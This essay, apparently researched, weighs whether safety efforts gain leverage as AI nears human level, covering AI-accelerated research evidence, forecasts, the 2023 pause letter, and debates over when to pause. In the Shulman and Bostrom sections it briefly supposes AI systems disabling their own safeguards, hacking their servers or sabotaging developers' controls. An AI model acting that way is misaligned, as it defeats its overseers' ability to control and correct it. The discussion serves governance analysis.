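# Whether the approach of human-level AI gives safety efforts more leverage over regulation, coordination and research funding

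## What human-level AI is and why influence over it might change as it nears

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does most intellectual jobs at least as well as a skilled person. As of December 2026, few researchers claim that such a system exists, but AI companies report that their models do a growing share of the research used to build the next ones. People who work on the risks of advanced AI disagree about how their influence will change as human-level AI gets closer. Some expect it to peak around the time AI matches human ability, because the danger will be obvious by then. Others expect that period to be too short, too profitable or too confused for anyone to use it well.

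They disagree about leverage, meaning how much a given effort (a law, a month of delay, a dollar) lowers the risk from AI. A law that passes early has years to work, but its drafters must guess what to regulate. Later drafters know the dangers better but face richer companies and a faster technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei connects this trade-off with the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei runs Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models). He writes that policymakers in 2023 and 2024 saw AI as something like the latest consumer app, and that even willing ones would have struggled to design the right rules, so Anthropic settled for backing laws that require disclosure. He now calls the evidence of AI's power and risks "undeniable"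 and wants mandatory outside testing, with a government power to block dangerous releases. But he also warns that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses.

### Terms and blurred thresholds

"Most intellectual jobs" is a loose standard, and forecasters tighten it in different ways. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider only AI research in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their "superhuman AI researcher" arrives roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep the automated ones than employ the best human team in the world without any AI. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, is a higher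 standard than either.

Ability also varies within a single system. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own laboratory, gives its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The same generation of models has gone much further in mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI-driven advances in October alone surpassed those of the previous decade. AI may therefore pass people in one field while it still fails at routine work in another, so it will not reach human level on a single day. It makes more sense to speak of a near-human-level period, from when AI does much of AI research itself until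 it clearly surpasses people.

That period looks unstable because of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems and people do less and less of the work. OpenAI uses the term for any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI, and in that sense RSI has already begun. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reserves it for the point at which AI can train a more powerful successor autonomously, which no company claims to have reached. Anyone proposing a law to limit RSI has to choose between these meanings.

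### Three claims about rising leverage

The case for greater influence near human level rests on three claims. The first is that regulation becomes politically possible, because voters and lawmakers respond to abilities they can see and harms they have felt. The general objection is that legislatures are slow and much of the danger may stay hidden inside laboratories. Alexander gives only a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in less than three years, so researchers may encounter human-level systems long before most voters do.

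Another claim is that rivals gain reasons to coordinate. A company or government that fears losing control of its own systems has less to gain from winning a race to build them. But the reward for being slightly ahead also grows, and a slowdown protects nobody if a competitor can steal the work. Christiano holds this last worry strongly. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he thinks there is a good chance that if a laboratory built very powerful AI and held it back for safety, the systems or the techniques behind them would leak.

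The remaining claim concerns alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Funding and labour for it could grow quickly as AI nears human level, because alarmed companies and governments would pay for it and AI systems could do much of the work. But the same systems could also be used to make models more capable, and people would be relying on alignment research done by systems that may not be reliable.

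Each of these claims can be true without the others. A government might pass a strong law that its rivals abroad ignore, or companies might spend heavily on alignment research without slowing down. People who accept the claims also disagree about when to act. Some argue for saving a pause until AI is close to human level. Christiano expects that slowing down will be necessary later, but he wants to start now so that security and governance are ready by then.

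### Policy windows

Political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy in Washington, describes how a long-blocked policy suddenly passes. It distinguishes three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as something government should fix, often because of a disaster or a change in a statistic they follow. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and advocacy groups refine their proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is asking for them. The political stream consists of the public mood, elections, changes of administration and pressure from organised interests.

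A major change becomes likely when the streams meet. Someone with a proposal ready, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, attaches it to a pressing problem when politics allows action. That moment is a policy window, a short time in which a policy that was politically out of reach can pass. It closes when attention moves on, officials feel they have dealt with the matter, or the people who favoured action leave office. It can also close because nobody had a workable proposal ready.

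More capable AI feeds the problem stream more or less by itself, but people still have to write good legislation, and the effect on politics can go either way. Speaking after the congressional elections of November 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The president, however, opposes binding AI rules and still has his veto. Wiblin guesses that breaking the deadlock will take another warning shot (an event short of catastrophe that shows the danger). He argues that if willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times greater than today, many people should be drafting excellent legislation now, while there is time to think. On Kingdon's account, he is right that drafting should come first, because high leverage near human level would depend partly on proposals that people wrote when their leverage seemed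 low.

### How near the period is in December 2026

The evidence comes mostly from the companies. Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic calculated the figure itself, using ratings from its own models.

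OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, instead measure how often an agent completes a research task alone. OpenAI estimates that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. Infobae also reports that the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Colleagues who work on later stages of training still credited people with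 all of theirs.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to models and free usage, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express'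 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though it calls that number very uncertain. If speed-ups multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times, which is also Lifland and colleagues' estimate of the speed-up due to AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

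Even the doubling is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's own caveats, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the comparison years may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. Still, an outside estimate with redactions is better evidence than a company's word alone. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic did not adequately support its argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research.

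The November estimate matters because it falls at a threshold Anthropic set for itself. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, records in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company's later estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 times in September, in the safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, to about 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Ajeya Cotra of METR concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

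METR's work therefore replaces Anthropic's late-summer finding of no sustained doubling as the best estimate for October. It does not quite refute that finding, because its interval still includes rates well below two. OpenAI's November figures cannot settle the question, since they concern a different company and do not measure the overall pace of progress. McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands against its own safety policy. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic of the company reports that Amodei's position on 30 November was that no AI system can yet build its own successor, though one might soon.

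Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same autumn. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can grade, and that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts predict. His criticism is strong against the view that METR's doubling is a doubling of all research ability. It applies less directly to Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report of 20 November on publicly available models, add in the rest of their title that these capabilities "are getting harder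 to measure". That is a problem for any law or company promise that takes effect at a measured threshold.

On this evidence, the near-human-level period has probably begun, though AI is still at the low end of it. AI does a substantial part of the research at two leading companies, mostly by assisting people who choose the questions and correct the results.

### Forecasts, and how long the period may last

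Christiano gave the starkest forecast of the autumn. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, advises the US government's centre for AI standards and leads the Alignment Research Center, but he speaks only for himself in the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies do not slow down. Part of his reasoning is that AI research resembles mathematics and might see a surge like the one there, although it is messier and depends more on computing power.

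Alexander's forecast on Astral Codex Ten is much slower. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. The table lists both forecasts alongside others, including one by Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year of November 2026 | No slowdown |
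| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |

Differences in definition do not explain the gap between the first row and the last, because Christiano expects the harder milestone, superintelligence, and expects it sooner. Forecasts also moved fast after METR's report. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group around Lifland, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029; by 10 November all of them thought 2027 likely. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence also leaves a two-in-three chance that the year passes without it. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes from this spread that a good plan must work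 whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

How long the period lasts is a separate question from when it starts. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) distinguishes the automation of AI research from a runaway acceleration afterwards, which may not follow. He describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so produces more capable AI. With computing power held fixed, progress speeds up by itself only if one turn of the loop produces a larger gain than went in.

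METR's findings make Davidson much more confident that better models supply more research labour, and give him some evidence that extra research effort now produces more progress than it used to. They change his view least on whether extra labour adds much to research effort, since researchers need computing power to run experiments and more labour is of little use if they have to queue for it. He argues that a roughly twofold speed-up without such a shortage rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but that a shortage could still appear later. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but was not confident of this. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, and thinks the loop of AI speeding up AI research could either stall for lack of it or accelerate almost without limit. If the loop accelerates, the whole near-human-level period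 might fit within the two-year term of a single Congress, but if it stalls, the period could last through several elections, giving lawmakers time to correct a first attempt.

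## The 2023 call for a six-month pause and the argument for waiting

If the near-human-level period could begin and end within a single Congress, it matters whether people seek a slowdown before it starts or wait until it has begun. The question became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. In this debate, a pause means that one or more developers stop training or deploying more capable models. The signatories wanted this pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories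 and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Other AI research could continue.

The signatories of the March letter included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, a wiki page on the campaign, counts more than 30,000 signatures. No leading developer paused. In May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not require developers to stop any work, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the March letter, signed it.

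### What the attention of 2023 won and lost

Governments responded within the year. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the federal government and share its safety test results, but the order set no limit on training. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models.

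President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement. The two institutes still exist under new names. The American one is now the centre for AI standards that Christiano advises.

Seven weeks before the revocation, the policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024) concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety advocates had attempted too much in the policy window that ChatGPT opened. He doubted that their efforts had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. One reason was that they had to describe harms from systems that did not yet exist. For instance, they warned officials that AI could help people make dangerous pathogens, and some officials came away believing that the threat was imminent. When early evidence then suggested that current models added little to the danger, those who had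 given the warnings lost credibility.

Leicht's other explanation is that rules against future risks give companies new paperwork in the first year, while the benefits come later and nobody's life visibly improves in the meantime. That gives opponents time to organise, and he expects the coalition that fought California's 2024 safety bill to assemble faster next time. He would rather have spent the window building, funding and legally protecting the safety institutes, so that officials with an established reputation could make the case when the risks were plainer. He concedes that this reasoning is weaker if AI could jump from fairly harmless to catastrophic without a warning shot. On his account, advocates who thought 2023 was their only chance should have pushed harder.

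The revocation proved him right that the order was fragile, and the survival of the institutes fits his preference for institutions. The revocation is weaker evidence about timing, because a new president can cancel a predecessor's executive order whether it dates from 2023 or 2026. Advocates failed to get a federal statute in 2023, and nobody knows whether they would have had a better chance if they had stayed quiet until later.

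### Shulman's reasons for waiting

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of how superhuman AI might change the economy and government, gave the most influential argument for waiting. He told Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, why he supported the extinction statement but not the pause letter.

Shulman starts by asking what people would do with the extra time. Delay helps more when AI is more powerful, because there is more danger to reduce, and when AI is improving quickly, because the people trying to control it would otherwise fall behind. He expects both conditions to hold once AI can automate the work of improving AI. Technical and economic change would then speed up enormously, and the same systems might be able to break into the servers they run on and disable their own safeguards, or to undermine nuclear deterrence. Having six months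 rather than two to align them, or two years rather than two months, could make an enormous difference at that stage. In a six-month pause in 2023, people would have been studying much weaker systems.

*Pause For Thought*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, calls the resulting plan a "surgical pause". It argues that if the world is going to pause AI development for only six months, the best time is right before dangerous AI, because alignment researchers learn more from experimenting on more advanced models. Many supporters of waiting add that near-human-level AI could do much of the alignment research itself.

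Politics gives Shulman another reason. He thinks that clear evidence of spectacular abilities would create far more momentum for action than forecasts can.

His argument so far, that a later pause is better, is compatible with also having one now. But he also claims that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, can remove the chance of a later one. The developers most worried about extinction will be the ones who stop, so the least worried will gain on them. The United States and its allies lead in making advanced chips, and a pause by them alone would shift influence towards countries that carried on. He thinks the 2023 proposal made this worse because it covered the training of large models but left everyone free to build chip factories and data centres. Careful developers would then enter the dangerous period with a smaller lead, so they would have less time to spend on safety before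 a rival passed them.

He would therefore most like an international deal that regulates the pace of progress around the time AI fully automates AI research. His second choice is a race between large blocs of countries in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or 12 months on safety rather than two. He thinks a close race between companies, with no coordination, might be the worst outcome.

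Shulman made a large exception for a binding agreement backed by all the great powers, which he said he might see differently and called "much more suitable". The 2023 signatories had asked for a pause that included all key developers, with governments stepping in if necessary, so he objected less to their request than to the result he expected. Supporters of an early treaty can accept nearly everything he says about lost leads, because nobody would lose a lead under a treaty that worked.

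Wiblin suggested, and Shulman agreed, that at any given level of public concern, campaigners with limited influence should favour measures that reduce risk a lot and annoy their opponents little. A six-month moratorium would have infuriated people who wanted AI's benefits soon, in return for an uncertain gain in safety. Shulman ranked it far below alignment research and giving governments the ability to supervise a race between companies. He praised Biden's executive order because it let officials see what developers were training and step in as evidence of danger appeared, without giving up the option of a later pause. Waiting for evidence works only if someone who can act on it receives it, so the order's revocation damaged the case for waiting as well as the case for early rules.

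### Bostrom's model of when to pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models the choice mathematically and reaches a conclusion close to Shulman's. He asks what would be best for people alive today, setting aside the interests of future generations. On this view delay means more deaths, because about 170,000 people die every day and Bostrom expects a successful superintelligence to prevent most such deaths. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. He uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" without defining a boundary between them, but his argument depends on a system well above the human level as this debate usually defines it.

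In the simplest version of Bostrom's argument, people launch superintelligence now or never. He assumes that the average person has 40 more years to live without it, and that with it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that everyone dies at launch, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

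People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom lets the risk of catastrophe start at *p* and shrink at a constant rate *r*. Ordinary mortality is *m*₀ (1/40 a year) before launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400 a year) after a successful one. The launch date that gives the longest life expectancy is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately, if the formula gives zero or less. Roughly speaking, people should wait for as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than a year of ordinary deaths costs. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50%.

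| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The best delay is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Bostrom adds that the best delay usually becomes longer if people care less about the distant future, or value their thousandth year of life less than their fiftieth. It becomes shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

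For his timing argument, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety progresses at a constant rate and divides the future into two phases. Phase 1 runs from now until AGI is technically ready to deploy. He assumes moderate progress in this phase because researchers can study only AGI's weaker predecessors. Phase 2 is any deliberate delay between that point and full deployment. Researchers can then examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then about a year of progress that is still fast, then several years at roughly the Phase 1 rate, and very little after that.

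Because the gains are concentrated at the start of Phase 2, the best pause in many of his scenarios begins once AGI exists and lasts from a few months to a few years. If people could also control the length of Phase 1, they would often do best to shorten it to reach the productive months sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, researchers do not know how dangerous the system is but can run tests that riskier systems fail more often. People then do better with a rule than with a fixed launch date. Under the rule, they launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

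However, the model assumes the burst of safety progress, and most of its conclusion depends on that assumption. If researchers learned no faster with the finished system than with its predecessors, there would be no special reason to save the pause for Phase 2. The model also assumes that the main risk arises only at launch. Bostrom examines a world that grows more dangerous once AGI is possible, with ordinary mortality doubling to 1/20 a year, and finds that the best pause gets shorter. But a system able to escape or sabotage its developer's safeguards could cause a catastrophe inside the laboratory during the months he sets aside for studying it. Shulman worries about this risk, which would favour a pause somewhat earlier than Bostrom's, while the system is still too weak to defeat the people testing it.

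Bostrom's choice of whose interests to count matters as much. A catastrophe that kills everyone also prevents all later generations from existing, and anyone who gives those generations even modest weight should accept a longer delay for a smaller risk. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse their interests too, and that any overall judgement must take them into account. Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is right about the advice for Phase 1, but Bostrom says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

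Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, some of which support Shulman's argument. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to try again. If campaigners call for a pause and fail, and no disaster follows, officials may ignore their next warning. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, capabilities could leap when it ends, or the pause might never end. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading company uses its own lead to work on safety, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any current lead is a few months at most, so this kind of pause would often be shorter than the delays that come out best in his own model.

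### The case against waiting

In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (July 2026), Michael Dickens accepts that an immediate pause would be difficult but argues that a later one would be even harder. He counts AI as human-level when it can do most jobs, including physical ones, at least as well as skilled people.

Profit is the most obvious obstacle. Human-level AI would be worth so much that investors and company lobbyists would fight a pause much harder than they would today. Shulman expects evidence of great ability to raise political will, but the same evidence would also strengthen the financial case for continuing, so lawmakers would have to weigh a possible danger against money already being made.

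Dickens also expects hidden research to become easier. An AI that can speed up safety work can also speed up capabilities work, probably by more, because capability gains are easier to measure and AI tends to be best at tasks with measurable results. That fits METR's caution that the benchmarks behind its own estimate favour tasks that are easy to check. If a project that once needed a team of specialists needs only one person with a good model, inspectors will struggle to find it. But if progress still requires large experiments in large data centres, a secret project will remain hard to hide, however few people work on it.

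Dickens also argues that people may be poorly placed to make good decisions when the time comes. A company that plans to use its lead for safety work at the last moment must choose between a certain loss of profit and a possible disaster, which a rival may cause anyway. Dickens does not believe that executives could judge the risk fairly under so much pressure to continue. He also thinks cheap AI labour would change the economy and society so much that earlier plans might no longer fit. A government facing mass unemployment, for example, might lack the attention or stability to negotiate a treaty.

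Dickens acknowledges, against his own argument, that anger over unemployment could outweigh the financial pressure to carry on, because the public already dislikes AI and people who lose their jobs to it will dislike it more. He hopes it will. But if AI takes over most jobs only years after it becomes able to do them, as Alexander expects, the anger could peak after the months when a pause would have helped most.

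In *ai pause the case for asap*, Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues for acting now because nobody can stop AI development at a chosen moment. Slowing it takes time, and progress continues while people arrange to do so. She also argues that the danger is hard to judge. Some current models seem somewhat dangerous, nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are, and by the time everyone feels sure, it will be far too late to start slowing down.

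One reader of her post laid out how long a pause might take to arrange. Campaigners have to win over officials and the public, specialists have to work out how to track chips, and countries have to negotiate, probably fail, and negotiate again. The eventual agreement might not take effect for another two years. Another reader replied that a frightened American government could very quickly order the few big domestic laboratories to stop, then work out the details and negotiate with China afterwards. They can both be right, because an emergency order could arrive in days but would cover only one country and might not last, while a pause that binds rivals needs years of preparation.

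### Whether an early pause uses up a later one

Grace describes the opposing view as a belief in "pausing credit", a fixed allowance that people can use only once. She thinks a successful pause would instead build support for further ones, because many people withhold support in the belief that a pause is impossible, and it would show them otherwise. It would also leave behind the means to regulate AI, such as inspectors, legal powers and agreed definitions. She argues that most people dislike AI but feel powerless against it, and would become more active if they saw governments control it.

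Commenters on *ai pause the case for asap* discussed whether an early pause would make a later one more likely, using the COVID-19 pandemic as a comparison. The pandemic gave governments practice at emergency measures but also turned many citizens against such measures. Several commenters doubted the comparison, since stopping a few laboratories would disturb daily life far less than a lockdown. One put the odds at about 50-50 and thought an early pause might backfire if China caught up during a unilateral pause, or if opponents could point out that it had reduced little immediate risk.

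Pauses in other fields mostly support Grace's argument, though none of those fields closely resembles AI. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the others followed, but in 1963 all three signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in 2017 and ordered a new halt in 2025. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for a planned three months, and within months its parliament voted to abandon nuclear power. In each case the first pause did not rule out another, even when it collapsed. The German case also shows that a temporary halt can become permanent, as Bostrom feared.

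None of these cases involved a private company giving up a commercial lead to a rival that kept going, and Shulman's argument is about leads. A developer that is four months ahead and stops for four months has no lead left for a later pause. Political support is different, because campaigners can gain it by winning. An early pause by one company therefore probably uses up its chance to pause later, but an early pause by all the main developers probably doesn't, unless it goes so badly that people regret it. Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "pause" for both a single company stopping and all the main developers stopping.

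### A worked example

Some invented numbers can illustrate where the two sides differ. Suppose a six-month pause now would bring one unit of safety benefit, and campaigners have a 5% chance of getting it. Its expected value is 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. A six-month pause near human level might bring six units, because the danger would be closer and researchers would have better systems to study. If campaigners then have a 10% chance of getting the pause, and there is a 30% chance that the period near human level lasts long enough for anyone to use it, the expected value is 6 × 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.18. That is more than three times the value of pausing now, so with these numbers waiting is better.

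If the chance of getting the later pause drops from 10% to 2% and nothing else changes, the later pause's value falls to 6 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.036, and waiting becomes the worse option. The two options are equal when that chance is about 2.8%.

Shulman and Bostrom mainly defend the later pause's benefit of six. Dickens and Grace do not need to deny it, and most of their arguments concern the other two numbers for the later pause. Profit, biased judgement and social disruption lower the 10%, while visible danger and lost jobs raise it. The 30% depends on how fast AI improves once it does most of its own research, and on how long governments take to act. Hidden research would lower the six, since a pause improves safety less if many people evade it. Shulman would also dispute the early pause's benefit of one. He thinks a voluntary pause by the most careful companies is probably bad on its merits,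 which would make that benefit negative.

Campaigners may be able to try both now and later, which the comparison so far leaves out. The case for trying now then depends on how the first attempt affects the second. Suppose Shulman's worry is entirely correct and any pause won now rules out a later one. Because an early campaign wins only 5% of the time, the chance of winning a later one falls only from 10% to 9.5%. Trying twice is worth 0.05 + (6 × 0.095 × 0.3) = 0.221, which is more than the 0.18 from waiting.

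An early campaign is far more likely to fail than to succeed, so the effect of failure matters much more than the effect of success. If an early win did no damage, a failed attempt would have to cut the later chance of success from 10% to about 7% before trying twice became worse than waiting. This makes Leicht's concern about lost credibility and organised opponents more serious than the fear of a pause that succeeds too soon. The record since 2023 is mildly reassuring. The Future of Life Institute's campaign failed completely, but the polling Wiblin cites and Amodei's support for binding rules suggest that its failure did not turn people against later action. The calculation leaves out the time campaigners could have spent on measures more likely to pass.

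By December 2026 the difference between pausing now and pausing later has also shrunk, because AI is already close to the stage at which Shulman said delay would start to become valuable. Dickens notes that campaigners need time to win political support and write workable rules, so a pause "as soon as possible" may not start until AI has reached human level. People who want an international pause at that point and people who want one immediately would therefore do much the same work this winter, on drafting rules, inspection methods and negotiation. They would still disagree about whether a single careful company should stop alone before any of that work is finished.

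## What lawmakers did after thalidomide, Chernobyl and COVID-19

Drafting rules early helps only if lawmakers use them once a danger becomes obvious. Political scientists who study disasters have found that lawmakers often don't. Kingdon, who described policy windows, also coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis that pushes officials to attend to a problem they had neglected. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined the idea precisely enough to test it on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

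Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms an identifiable place or group, or shows that such harm is possible in the future. Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time, which leaves an industry little time to prepare its own account. He calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get.

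It is also easier to win attention than to pass a law. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and that organised groups then try either to widen the issue or to contain it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives school shootings as a case where attention rises but policy usually doesn't change, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Even a new law may change little, since many laws passed after disasters only put more money into existing programmes.

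### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Thalidomide was a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of the women's babies were born with missing or shortened limbs. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the application, refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was too weak.

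Senator Estes Kefauver was already trying to change the drug laws for reasons unrelated to thalidomide. His antitrust subcommittee opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, he believed that patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising misled them. His bill would have required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to license their patents to competitors after three years. Morton Mintz, then a reporter at *The Washington Post*, recalls in Nieman Reports that Kefauver's opponents gutted the bill at a secret meeting in mid-1962, a few weeks before the thalidomide story appeared. The birth defects abroad had been widely known since April, so news of a foreign disaster was not enough to save the bill.

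One of Kefauver's aides then tipped off the *Post* about Kelsey, and Mintz's article appeared on 15 July 1962. Americans soon learned that Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for supposed trials. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* estimates that about 20,000 patients received them, at least 207 of them pregnant. The FDA links 17 deformed births in the United States to the drug, while Mintz says 10. Congress passed the bill unanimously in early October, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

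Much of the law he signed had little to do with thalidomide. Its most important provision required companies to show in well-controlled trials that a drug was effective. Kefauver had proposed this before the scandal, and it would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug worked as a sedative. Kelsey had stopped it under the 1938 law, which already required evidence of safety. The new law also gave the FDA control of prescription-drug advertising, required it to check whether drugs it had approved since 1938 worked, and restricted the sale of cheap generic drugs under expensive new names.

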